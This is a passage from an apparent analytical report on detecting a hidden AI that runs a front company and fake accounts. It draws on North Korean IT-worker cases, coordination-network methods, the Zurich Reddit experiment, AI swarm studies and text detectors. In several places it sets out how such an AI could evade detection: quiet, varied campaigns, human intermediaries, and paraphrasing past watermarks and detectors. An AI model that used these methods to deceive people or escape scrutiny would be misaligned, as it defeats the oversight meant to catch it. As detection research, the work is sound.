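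Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* covers another group of cases, from November 2025. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports on an October 2026 indictment whose claims prosecutors have yet to prove.

| Case | US firms affected | Revenue for the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman | Over 300 | $17 million |
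| Wang and Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million |
| November 2025 cases | Over 136 | Over $2.2 million |
| October 2026 indictment (alleged) | About 70 | Over $3 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding up the firms would be misleading, but the dollar amounts in all four total only about $27 million over several years. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites the US Treasury as saying that such schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024 alone, so prosecutors have probably dealt with a small part of this activity.

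*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security company Mandiant's review of the incidents it investigated in 2025, gives the best figure for how long individual placements lasted. The workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant handled, and several lasted over a year. The true median is probably longer, because the figure excludes workers who haven't been found. The networks behind them lasted much longer than a typical placement. The Wangs' ran from about 2021 until October 2024, and prosecutors say the two men in the latest indictment hosted laptops from 2019 to 2026.

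### What gave the workers away

Shared equipment was one of the most useful traces because searching a single home could expose many placements. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations in the Wang case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per location. In September 2026, they seized 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, fewer than five per home. This fits the FBI's observation that the North Koreans now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose less in each raid.

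Other clues came from the remote connections. Breached.company reports that Amazon noticed a delay of over 110 milliseconds in one worker's keystrokes, when 20 to 50 would be normal for someone in the United States. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a worker who gave himself away by using a VPN service popular with North Korean hackers.

DTEX, a company that investigates insider threats, found log-in sessions too long for one person to sustain. They averaged six or seven days, and one lasted three weeks, because several people were sharing one employee's desktop. CyberScoop's *The North Korea worker problem is bigger than you think* quotes DTEX's Rob Schuett: "We’re only really catching the dumb ones". He has an interest in the problem looking large, but careful workers are probably harder to catch than careless ones.

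Investigators used payment routes to help connect the participants, but they recovered little money. The 29 accounts they seized in the Wang case held tens of thousands of dollars, less than 2% of what the scheme earned. Many workers also change bank accounts, street addresses and online profiles unusually often, which is a clue too.

Nisos, a security company, also used a suspicious job applicant as an unwitting informant, working with law enforcement to keep him talking for several months (Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*). Nisos' earlier *DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes an arrangement in which a local person poses as the employee while the operative does the work, with each probably getting half the pay.

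The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable, because legitimate remote employees show many of the same signs. It recommends combining weak signals and says that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. The base-rate problem arises again here, even though investigators have years of confirmed examples to learn from.

Most of these traces exist because the worker has to pretend to be somewhere else. An AI that posed as a remote employee to earn wages would have to do the same and might leave the same evidence. But a search of Northmere's office would find only people doing their jobs, so the only traces of this kind left to investigate would be the payments and the people.

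Attribution was also easier than it would be for an AI. When hired freelancers do the work, an employer may see no sign of North Korea. The FBI attributes such schemes to North Korea partly because, in its experience, no other country runs them with comparable resources. That is reasonable while North Korea is the only known culprit, but if an AI used the same methods, investigators might well blame North Korea.

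### What people hired by AI agents know

Some people already knowingly take jobs from AI agents. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in 2026, lets agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. The tasks include making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) cites the platform's claim that over 776,000 people have signed up, and points out that no legal system grants personhood to the AI that hires them.

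Sign-ups are a poor guide to how much work gets done. Landes (2026) reported in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 workers, researchers could see only 83 profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel had 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. The site has been growing, however, and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it, lists an AI-managed laundromat among its live experiments.

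It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of the 303 paid tasks it examined on the site (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. This is evidence of automation rather than AI direction, since a person can write a script that posts tasks, and an AI can use the ordinary website. The study also found tasks involving credential fraud and impersonation, so some employers there already want human intermediaries for dishonest work.

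A worker on RentAHuman, a site that advertises AI employers, could testify about what the job was, when it came and how much it paid. If she said an AI had hired her, she would mostly be repeating what the site had led her to expect. A hidden controller would have no reason to use such a site, and a worker who found the same errand on a general job board would assume a person had posted it.

The marketplace may have better evidence than its workers, because its records can show which account posted a task, whether software posted it, what else the account ordered and how it paid. Those records could connect deliveries by forty couriers in forty cities to a single customer, even if each courier knew about only one parcel. Investigators would still need a reason to request the records.

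### Are human intermediaries a leak or a shield?

Each person a controller adds to a front might talk, so a larger front is harder to keep secret. An AI needs people for anything that requires a body, a signature or a passport. Suppose that each of the 14 people who work for Northmere, including its two lobbyists, has a 2% chance per year of giving the authorities useful information, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 25% in the first year and 76% within five years.

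The result depends heavily on the 2% figure, though, and people can report only what they notice. A bookkeeper who pays genuine invoices for a genuine company has nothing to report. If the jobs seem this ordinary and the chance is only 0.1% each, the risk of a leak falls to 1.4% in the first year and 7% within five years.

The North Korean cases suggest that even people who know they are doing something wrong can keep quiet for years. The six US facilitators in the Wang case together received nearly $700,000, and confessing would have meant prison. Kejia Wang, who knew that one of his overseas contacts was North Korean, was sentenced to nine years. These cases show that a leak isn't inevitable within a year or two, but we can't estimate a leak rate from them, since the public record doesn't show how many other schemes ended early because a facilitator talked.

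The North Koreans also use people who know much less. According to the FBI, some seek out Americans in financial trouble who are likely to follow instructions without question. Others pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the whole job. A freelancer who writes code for a client he has never met is in much the same position as someone working for a hidden AI.

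Giving each person a small task protects a controller only when the work can be divided that way. Running an electricity trader, unlike collecting parcels, requires somebody to sign the accounts, deal with the regulator and explain the firm's strategy to its staff. To gain serious economic or political influence, an AI would therefore need a few people who saw much of the operation. Northmere's director knows where the capital came from, what the lobbyists are asking for and which decisions were not hers. She doesn't know that her investor is an AI, but she could tell investigators that it never calls, never visits and replies at any hour.

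She would probably make a better witness than a guilty facilitator, if investigators thought to question her. She has no crime to hide and good reason to hand over her emails, contracts and payment details. She could also help investigators test the investor, as Nisos did with its applicant, by asking him to meet her. A refusal would prove little, since many investors value their privacy. A meeting would not be conclusive either, because the AI might have hired someone to attend. The FBI reports that North Korean workers already pay Americans to appear on camera and attend interviews in their place.

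## Can platforms find AI-run accounts by their coordination?

A controller that wants public support may not need to hire anyone. Opening a social media account usually takes an email address or a phone number, and a language model can write the posts. Suppose the AI behind Northmere Trading also ran 30 accounts posing as residents who wanted a new data centre in their town. Investigators would have no director to question and no passport to check, so they would have to start with what the accounts did.

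Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the usual name for accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Meta's definition, quoted in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026), adds that fake accounts must be "central to the operation". Coordination and inauthenticity can occur separately. A trade union may openly ask its members to post on the same morning, and a man may run a single account under a false identity without coordinating with anyone.

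Outside researchers can usually measure only the coordination among accounts. Di Marco and colleagues, who studied tweets about the 2019 British election, described the accounts in their data as coordinated but did not call them inauthentic, because the data couldn't show whether the accounts were genuine.

### Why judging single accounts stopped working

Early bot detectors scored one account at a time, using features such as its profile, how often it posted and how repetitive its text was. Researchers trained them on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, but the labels were often poor. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which hired annotators labelled social spambots with less than 24% accuracy.

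Accounts that look normal individually can look strange together. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) note that it is unremarkable for one account to change its username, but a group of accounts is unlikely to pass the same names around by coincidence. When they ran a bot detector on three sets of coordinated accounts, most accounts in two of the sets got human-like scores.

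Some of those accounts probably did belong to humans. Investigators who look for coordination don't need to decide whether a person or a program typed each post. They could catch a front that mixed AI-run accounts with paid human ones, but this would show only that the accounts were under common control, not that an AI directed them.

### How to build a coordination network

Pacheco and colleagues combined many earlier techniques into one general method. Investigators first guess what independent users would rarely do alike, such as reposting the same obscure material. They then list what each account did, give common actions less weight, and calculate how similar each pair of accounts is. Finally, they link only the most similar pairs and identify the groups those links form.

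A hypothetical platform has 1,000 accounts, including A, B and C. A has reposted three items: a news story about a blackout, a report on electricity tariffs and a councillor's speech. B has reposted the same report and speech, plus a local petition. C has reposted the news story and two posts about football. In total, 500 accounts reposted the news story, while only 10 reposted each of the other items.

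A common weight for each post is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that reposted it. The news story gets log(1,000/500), or about 0.3, and the others get log(1,000/10), or 2. The similarity of two accounts is then the cosine of their lists of weights, calculated by multiplying their weights for each post, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' magnitudes. It ranges from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical behaviour.

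For A and B, the two shared posts contribute 2 × 2 each, or 8 in total. The sizes of their lists are √(0.3² + 2² + 2²) = 2.84 and √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.46, so the similarity is 8 / (2.84 × 3.46), or 0.81.

| Pair | Reposted by both | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Report, speech | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| A and C | News story | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| B and C | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

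The weights nearly eliminate the tie between A and C, who have only a famous news story in common. If investigators keep only ties above 0.5, A and B form a group and C drops out. As in address clustering, groups form through chains of ties, so one false tie can merge two innocent groups.

Three reposts would be too few in practice. When Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, they excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties.

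Researchers used the same steps on other kinds of behaviour. To find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies together, they looked for accounts that repeatedly posted in the same half-hour periods. To find accounts that reworded the same message, they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. Investigators can also compare links, images or text.

The cut-off is the weakest part of the method. Investigators who always keep the top 0.5% of ties will flag some even on a platform where nobody is coordinating. A better test would estimate how much similarity arises by chance, for example by randomly shuffling who reposted what and recalculating the ties. Pacheco and colleagues left this for later work and recommended inspecting the groups by hand.

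### What only platforms can see

Platforms have much better evidence than the public does. They can see an account's device, network address, recovery phone number or email address, and the card used to pay for its adverts. If 12 of Northmere's supposed residents had paid for adverts with the same card, the platform could link their accounts even if they never posted about the same thing.

As with company records, rare links are stronger evidence than common ones, so a shared payment card matters far more than a shared university network address. But even rare links can be innocent. A family may share a tablet, and a marketing agency may run the accounts of 40 unrelated shops from one office.

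Investigators could also use these records to follow a network beyond the platform. They could trace a payment card to a bank, or a rented server to a company that knows who pays for it. For an AI-run network, these may be the most useful leads, because investigators cannot tell from the posts where the instructions came from.

Outsiders have little way of checking how well platforms use this evidence. Researchers often test their own methods against accounts that platforms have taken down, but *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that lists of these accounts are incomplete and over-represent the kinds of operation that platforms already detect. A method can therefore score well on them and still fail to find the operations that platforms miss.

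Platforms also have mixed motives for finding fake accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that these accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue.

### Tests on AI-run accounts

At least one real network of accounts that apparently used ChatGPT was detectable by its coordination. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2024) identified 1,140 such accounts on Twitter, which promoted suspicious websites, used stolen images, and replied to and retweeted one another in a dense cluster. The text classifiers of the time could not tell them from human accounts. But according to Qiao and colleagues, the dataset came from bots that had accidentally revealed themselves in their tweets, so a more careful network might not have attracted attention.

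Qiao and colleagues built a simulation from stored Reddit data so they could test detectors on accounts they knew for certain to be human or AI. It contained 1,907 real users of six news forums and 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The AI accounts had instructions to spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine and to hide it among ordinary discussion of the news.

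The study then tested eleven detectors on telling the two kinds of account apart. Calling every account human would have been right 66% of the time. A detector that used only the text was right 51% of the time, and the best one that used only profile and activity data was right 78% of the time. The best detector overall, which also used the network of who replied to whom, was right 90% of the time.

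That 90% is probably too optimistic. The human data came from the past, so no human in the simulation could reply to an AI account. The network detectors could use this gap, which wouldn't exist on a live platform. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, the detectors' performance fell at first, then recovered as more links were reversed. The researchers also classified accounts one by one and did not try to find the group behind them, so the test is better evidence about the limits of the older approach than about coordination networks.

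*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI accounts would coordinate without a human telling them how. The researchers simulated a small social network with 50 accounts, all run by the same language model. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users with varied views. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation, three times each. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they regularly proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a plan.

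| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning | Ordinary accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaigners behaved alike even when they didn't know who their teammates were, which is encouraging for detection because coordination networks pick up similar posts and reposts. But Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector, and nobody had asked the campaigners to avoid one. The comparison also exaggerates how unusual the campaigners were. Ten copies of one model promoting the same candidate will write similar posts, but so might ten sincere human supporters. Comparing the campaigners with uncoordinated supporters of the same candidate would have been more informative.

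Humans chose the agents' goal and put it in the prompts, so the paper's emphasis on coordination without human guidance needs qualifying. According to the main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but the appendix describes the prompt naming their teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The jump in mutual reposting from 82% to 96% may therefore be partly due to those instructions. The goal-only version avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that coordination can arise without a plan.

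### Loud and quiet campaigns

*TeleTwin*, from October 2026, is the most useful test because it hides AI campaigns among real messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging platform. They added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to this data at a time. Each contained ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four more that pushed a fictional story. The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign, generated each three times, and never posted any of it online.

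They scored every channel by its five strongest ties to other channels, after adjusting for how much each one posted. Without that adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign's channels, because they cover the same events and so publish many similar posts.

| What the detector compares | AUROC when the campaign leaves that trace | AUROC when it doesn't, or leaves less |
| --- | --- | --- |
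| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 (posts within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vaguer stories) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, with vaguer stories) |

A detector for shared links was likewise perfect when campaign posts carried the same link and useless when they didn't. A detector that compares the meaning of posts worked far better than any of the others. It turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. It found campaigns split evenly between Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

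The detector would have been of little use to an analyst looking for the quiet campaigns, despite its AUROC of 0.94. On average, only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, and when each channel told the story in its own style, usually none did. The rest were real channels that happened to resemble one another. Campaign channels also made up about 5% of the total in these tests, probably a much higher share than a platform would face.

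Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where AI agents also ran most of the ordinary channels. Comparing the meaning of posts worked barely better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61, even for the loud campaigns it had found perfectly in the real data. The simulated channels all used the same model to react to the same news, which made a typical one about 40 times as similar to its neighbours as a real channel is to its own. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than in the first test, but this probably mattered less.

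If more people let AI write their posts, real platforms might start to look more like this simulation. They would have to change a lot to become as uniform, since people use different models and have different things to say. But even a small shift would make quiet campaigns harder to find.

When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, 10 to 15 of them began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector also flagged some of them as part of the campaign. On a real platform, an investigator could wrongly conclude that Northmere ran the accounts of people it had only persuaded.

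### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-documented test on unsuspecting people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone.

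The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months. Some replies were generic and some imitated the forum's style. Others were tailored to the age, gender and politics that another AI had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The accounts claimed invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

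The AI accounts were persuasive. Forum users can award a "delta" when they change their minds, and the AI accounts received 137 from 1,783 comments, a rate of less than 8%. The Decoder reports success rates of 17% to 18% for the generic and personalised versions, compared with about 3% for human users. The 17% to 18% rates must use a different count, so the comparison with humans needs some caution.

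The users reportedly didn't notice that they were talking to an AI. This evidence is weakened by the forum's discouraging members from voicing such suspicions, since some may have kept theirs to themselves. In an announcement preserved in the AI Incident Database, the moderators had to suspend normal practice and explain how members could discuss fake AI accounts without breaking one of the forum's rules.

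Reddit and the forum's moderators missed the experiment too. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief lawyer, said that neither knew about it beforehand and that the company learned of it only after it ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators found out from the researchers, who described their message as "part of a disclosure step" in the study (Ho, 2025).

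Reddit's spam filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts and "shadowbanned" them, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum repost of news coverage. The figure is second-hand, but the moderators' announcement in the AI Incident Database listed "active" AI accounts, which is consistent with Reddit having already restricted others.

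If the figure is right, Reddit restricted 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) as spam and recognised none of them as part of an AI experiment. A spam filter may react to a new account that posts too often, whether a person or an AI writes the comments, and the operator can go on using the accounts that remain. Reddit evidently didn't connect the 21 restrictions to one another or use them to find the other 13 accounts.

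A coordination network might not have found them either. If all 34 accounts had been active throughout, each would have posted less than one comment every two days. They also replied to different people about different subjects, so they would have had few links, topics or reposts in common. Reddit might have connected them through its private records, but somebody would have needed a reason to check them.

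The experiment shows how hard it was to notice AI-written comments, but not how hard it would be to notice an AI acting for its own ends, because human researchers set the goal. The researchers also said they had reviewed every comment for harmful content, in a statement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). That review may also have removed some mistakes that would have revealed that the accounts were AI-run.

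The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study as important to society. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action and banned all the accounts. The team eventually decided not to publish its results. Academics are therefore unlikely to repeat the experiment, and whoever runs the next covert operation on this scale may not disclose it.

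### Political comments in real people's names

Operators can also send political messages in the names of real people. In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, received more than 20,000 comments opposing its proposed rules on gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported that the campaign behind the comments had used CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the district.

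Those replies show that somebody used names without permission, but not how many of the other comments were genuine or how much of the text AI wrote. Many senders may have been real opponents using AI for ordinary help with wording.

Separating the two groups with a coordination network would have been difficult. Most people who comment on a regulation do so once, so they have no history of reposts or posting times to compare, and similar wording is normal in a letter-writing campaign. The staff's check worked because each stolen name belonged to a real person who could deny writing the comment. It would not have worked on the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit, because there was no real person to ask.

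### Genuine movements look coordinated too

Coordination networks are used to detect accounts that act alike, but members of genuine campaigns share the same links, use the same hashtags and post at the same time because an organiser has asked them to. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, note that civil society groups may also all draw attention to an issue at once without having agreed to do so.

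The original case studies include several such ambiguous groups. In tweets about the 2018 US elections, the largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day had 404 accounts. All had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. If the owners signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws, they were real people expressing their own opinions with a shared tool. The method also found coordinated groups on both sides of the Hong Kong protests and of the argument over the White Helmets. Even the share button on a news website can produce false positives because it gives thousands of strangers the same text to post.

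The errors can also fall mainly on particular political communities. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest *TeleTwin* campaign, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels. With ten campaign channels among about 195 real ones, that means flagging roughly 32 real channels to catch eight from the campaign. The detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 16% of the pro-Russian ones, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones.

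This isn't a consistent bias against one side. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their exact percentage means little. The common factor seems to be that some communities repeat the same sources more than others. A platform that suspended accounts on this evidence could unintentionally silence much of one side of an argument.

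Malkamäki and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of evidence and asking whether the accounts disclose what they are doing. Disclosure is a helpful test because a trade union, for example, can say that it organised its members' posts. But secrecy doesn't prove manipulation, since dissidents in a dictatorship have good reason to hide their names. For Northmere's supposed residents, it might be better to check whether anyone in the town has met them.

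### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could make influence campaigns much harder to recognise. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied styles, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Co-author Filippo Menczer knows the limits of the coordination-network method well, having helped develop it.

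They argue that existing detection methods look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. A swarm could remove much of that similarity by pursuing one goal through accounts that differ in language, timing and personality. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. Detection would then be an arms race, and its realistic aim would be to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, not to prevent it altogether.

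The tests support part of this. *TeleTwin* shows that varied wording and timing defeat the older detectors, and that a quiet campaign can disappear among real channels even when the detector compares meaning. But the agents that Orlando and colleagues studied clustered tightly when left to themselves. A swarm also has to repeat its message often enough to matter, and the loud campaigns in *TeleTwin* were easy to find. Nobody has measured how quiet a campaign can be and still change an election or a planning decision. The Reddit accounts persuaded people with few comments each, but they changed individual minds on scattered subjects rather than shifting public opinion on a single issue.

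Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor coordination continuously, submit to outside audits and give independent researchers access to data. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, which may be the only way to study how swarms behave before they are common. In *TeleTwin*, though, the same detector was perfect against loud campaigns in real data and nearly useless in the simulation, so a platform that relied on simulations alone could reject a good detector or adopt a bad one.

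Another proposal is to have users prove that they are human, perhaps while staying anonymous to everyone else. This would make it much more expensive to run thousands of accounts that have no human user. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that many people lack identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A controller that already employs people would not need to hijack accounts. Northmere's two lobbyists, for example, could pass the check and post from their own.

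## What does AI-text detection prove?

Northmere's director has never met her investor, but she has hundreds of emails from him. If investigators could show that a language model wrote those emails, they would have good evidence of automation. They could run the same test on the supposed residents' posts and on the letters Northmere's lobbyists send to regulators.

### How the detectors work

*Predictability tests* run a text through a language model and measure how well the model would have predicted it. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. People choose unlikely words more often, so a predictable text is more likely to be AI-written.

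The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gave to each word. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. If four words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, about the same as if each word had been one of three equally likely options. If they had probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.01, it is 11.2.

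Contracts and official notices are predictable whoever writes them, so newer tests try to correct for the type of text. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how much less probable the text becomes, because changes to AI text tend to make it less probable. Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with a second number, which measures how improbable one language model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model. The second number is high for unusual subjects, whoever is writing about them.

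Developers build *trained classifiers* by collecting texts they believe to be human- or AI-written and adjusting a neural network until it scores the AI texts higher. Pangram and GPTZero, two leading commercial detectors, work this way. Classifiers can pick up habits of wording that nobody has identified, but they may fail on text from a new model or on an unfamiliar kind of writing.

*Watermarks* are patterns that a model's developer adds to its output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token to make a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model then favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who can recreate the lists can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a person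 writing 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using 140 or more is below one in ten million. In one test on news articles, the scheme caught 99.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

A watermark helps only if the controller uses a model that applies it. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major developers would have to take part. Even then, a controller could run a model with downloadable weights on a rented computer, where no developer can enforce a watermark. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a human wrote the text. Detecting a watermark is stronger evidence that the text came from an AI, but people can forge watermarks. The same researchers learned enough of one scheme's green lists to help a person write text that tested as watermarked.

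A developer could also store everything its models write and search the archive for a match, as *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes. This would especially help Northmere, because a match might lead to the customer account that produced the email. However, Sadasivan and colleagues cut the method's accuracy from 100% to below 60% by having another model reword the text repeatedly. Storing everyone's conversations is also a serious privacy problem.

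### A limit on judging text by its wording

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that no detector can do well if AI text is similar enough to human text. They measure similarity by the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the AI is as likely as humans to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

1. At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the chance that an AI text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the chance that a human text does.
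2. TV is the largest possible gap between those two chances, for any set of texts. The true positive rate therefore cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV. It also cannot exceed 1.
3. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees, and reaches the top of the square when the false positive rate is 1 − TV.
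4. The only area above this curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square gives AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV between human and AI text | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

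The last column matters more to investigators. Even at a TV of 0.5, where human and AI text differ a great deal, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must miss about half of AI texts.

The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but how much it limits real detectors depends on the total variation distance between human text and the output of today's models. Nobody can measure that distance directly because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for simplified output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that larger GPT-2 models were closer to human text. They expect the trend to continue as models improve. That may be wrong for chat assistants, since developers train them to be helpful rather than to write like a typical person. But an AI imitating one investor might get much closer to that person's writing.

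Watermarks partly avoid the limit because they are designed to make AI text different from human text. Searching a developer's archive avoids it entirely, since a match doesn't depend on style.

### Pooling many texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argued that investigators often have more than one text. Suppose that a test flags 55% of AI-written emails and 45% of human ones. It is nearly useless for a single email. But given 100 emails from each sender, it would flag about 55 from an AI and about 45 from a person. Ranking senders by this count would put a random AI above a random person about 92% of the time, or over 99% of the time with 400 emails each.

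If TV is above zero, the best possible AUROC approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows. Reaching a given AUROC takes a number of texts roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the number needed.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same kind of source, instead of one, raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else about the set-up probably helped.

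Sadasivan and colleagues objected that real samples may be few and are rarely independent, because sentences in one document resemble each other. Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version of their result for dependent texts, which requires more texts. Both groups are right about the mathematics but disagree about which situation investigators will usually face.

Pooling also requires knowing which texts belong together. This is easy for the investor's emails, which all come from one address. It is harder for Northmere's 30 supposed residents, who may post only a few short comments each. Investigators would first have to link the accounts through the coordination signals or platform records discussed earlier. If they mistakenly included ten real residents, the pooled result would reflect a mixture of those residents' comments and the suspect accounts' comments.

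A more serious problem is that pooling can turn a consistent error into near-certainty. The calculation above assumes that a human sender writes like the average human. If a real investor wrote formal English that the test flagged 55% of the time, 400 of his emails would produce the same result as 400 from the AI. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native writers.

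### The case for commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them and an older open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. The table gives the results when a score above 0.5 counts as AI.

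| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every model and genre, which by the formula above requires a TV of at least 0.93. The theoretical limit therefore hardly constrained detection of these assistants' ordinary writing in 2025. Pangram also did well on most passages under 50 words, and it detected nearly all the longer AI passages even after they were run through a commercial rewriting tool designed to disguise them. GPTZero missed about half or more of the disguised passages in most categories.

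No false positives in 1,992 passages is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, testing one text from each of the 10 million firms in the earlier base-rate example could produce up to 15,000 false alarms. The human passages also came from public datasets, which the detectors' developers may have used for training. If so, the test would overstate the detectors' accuracy on new human writing.

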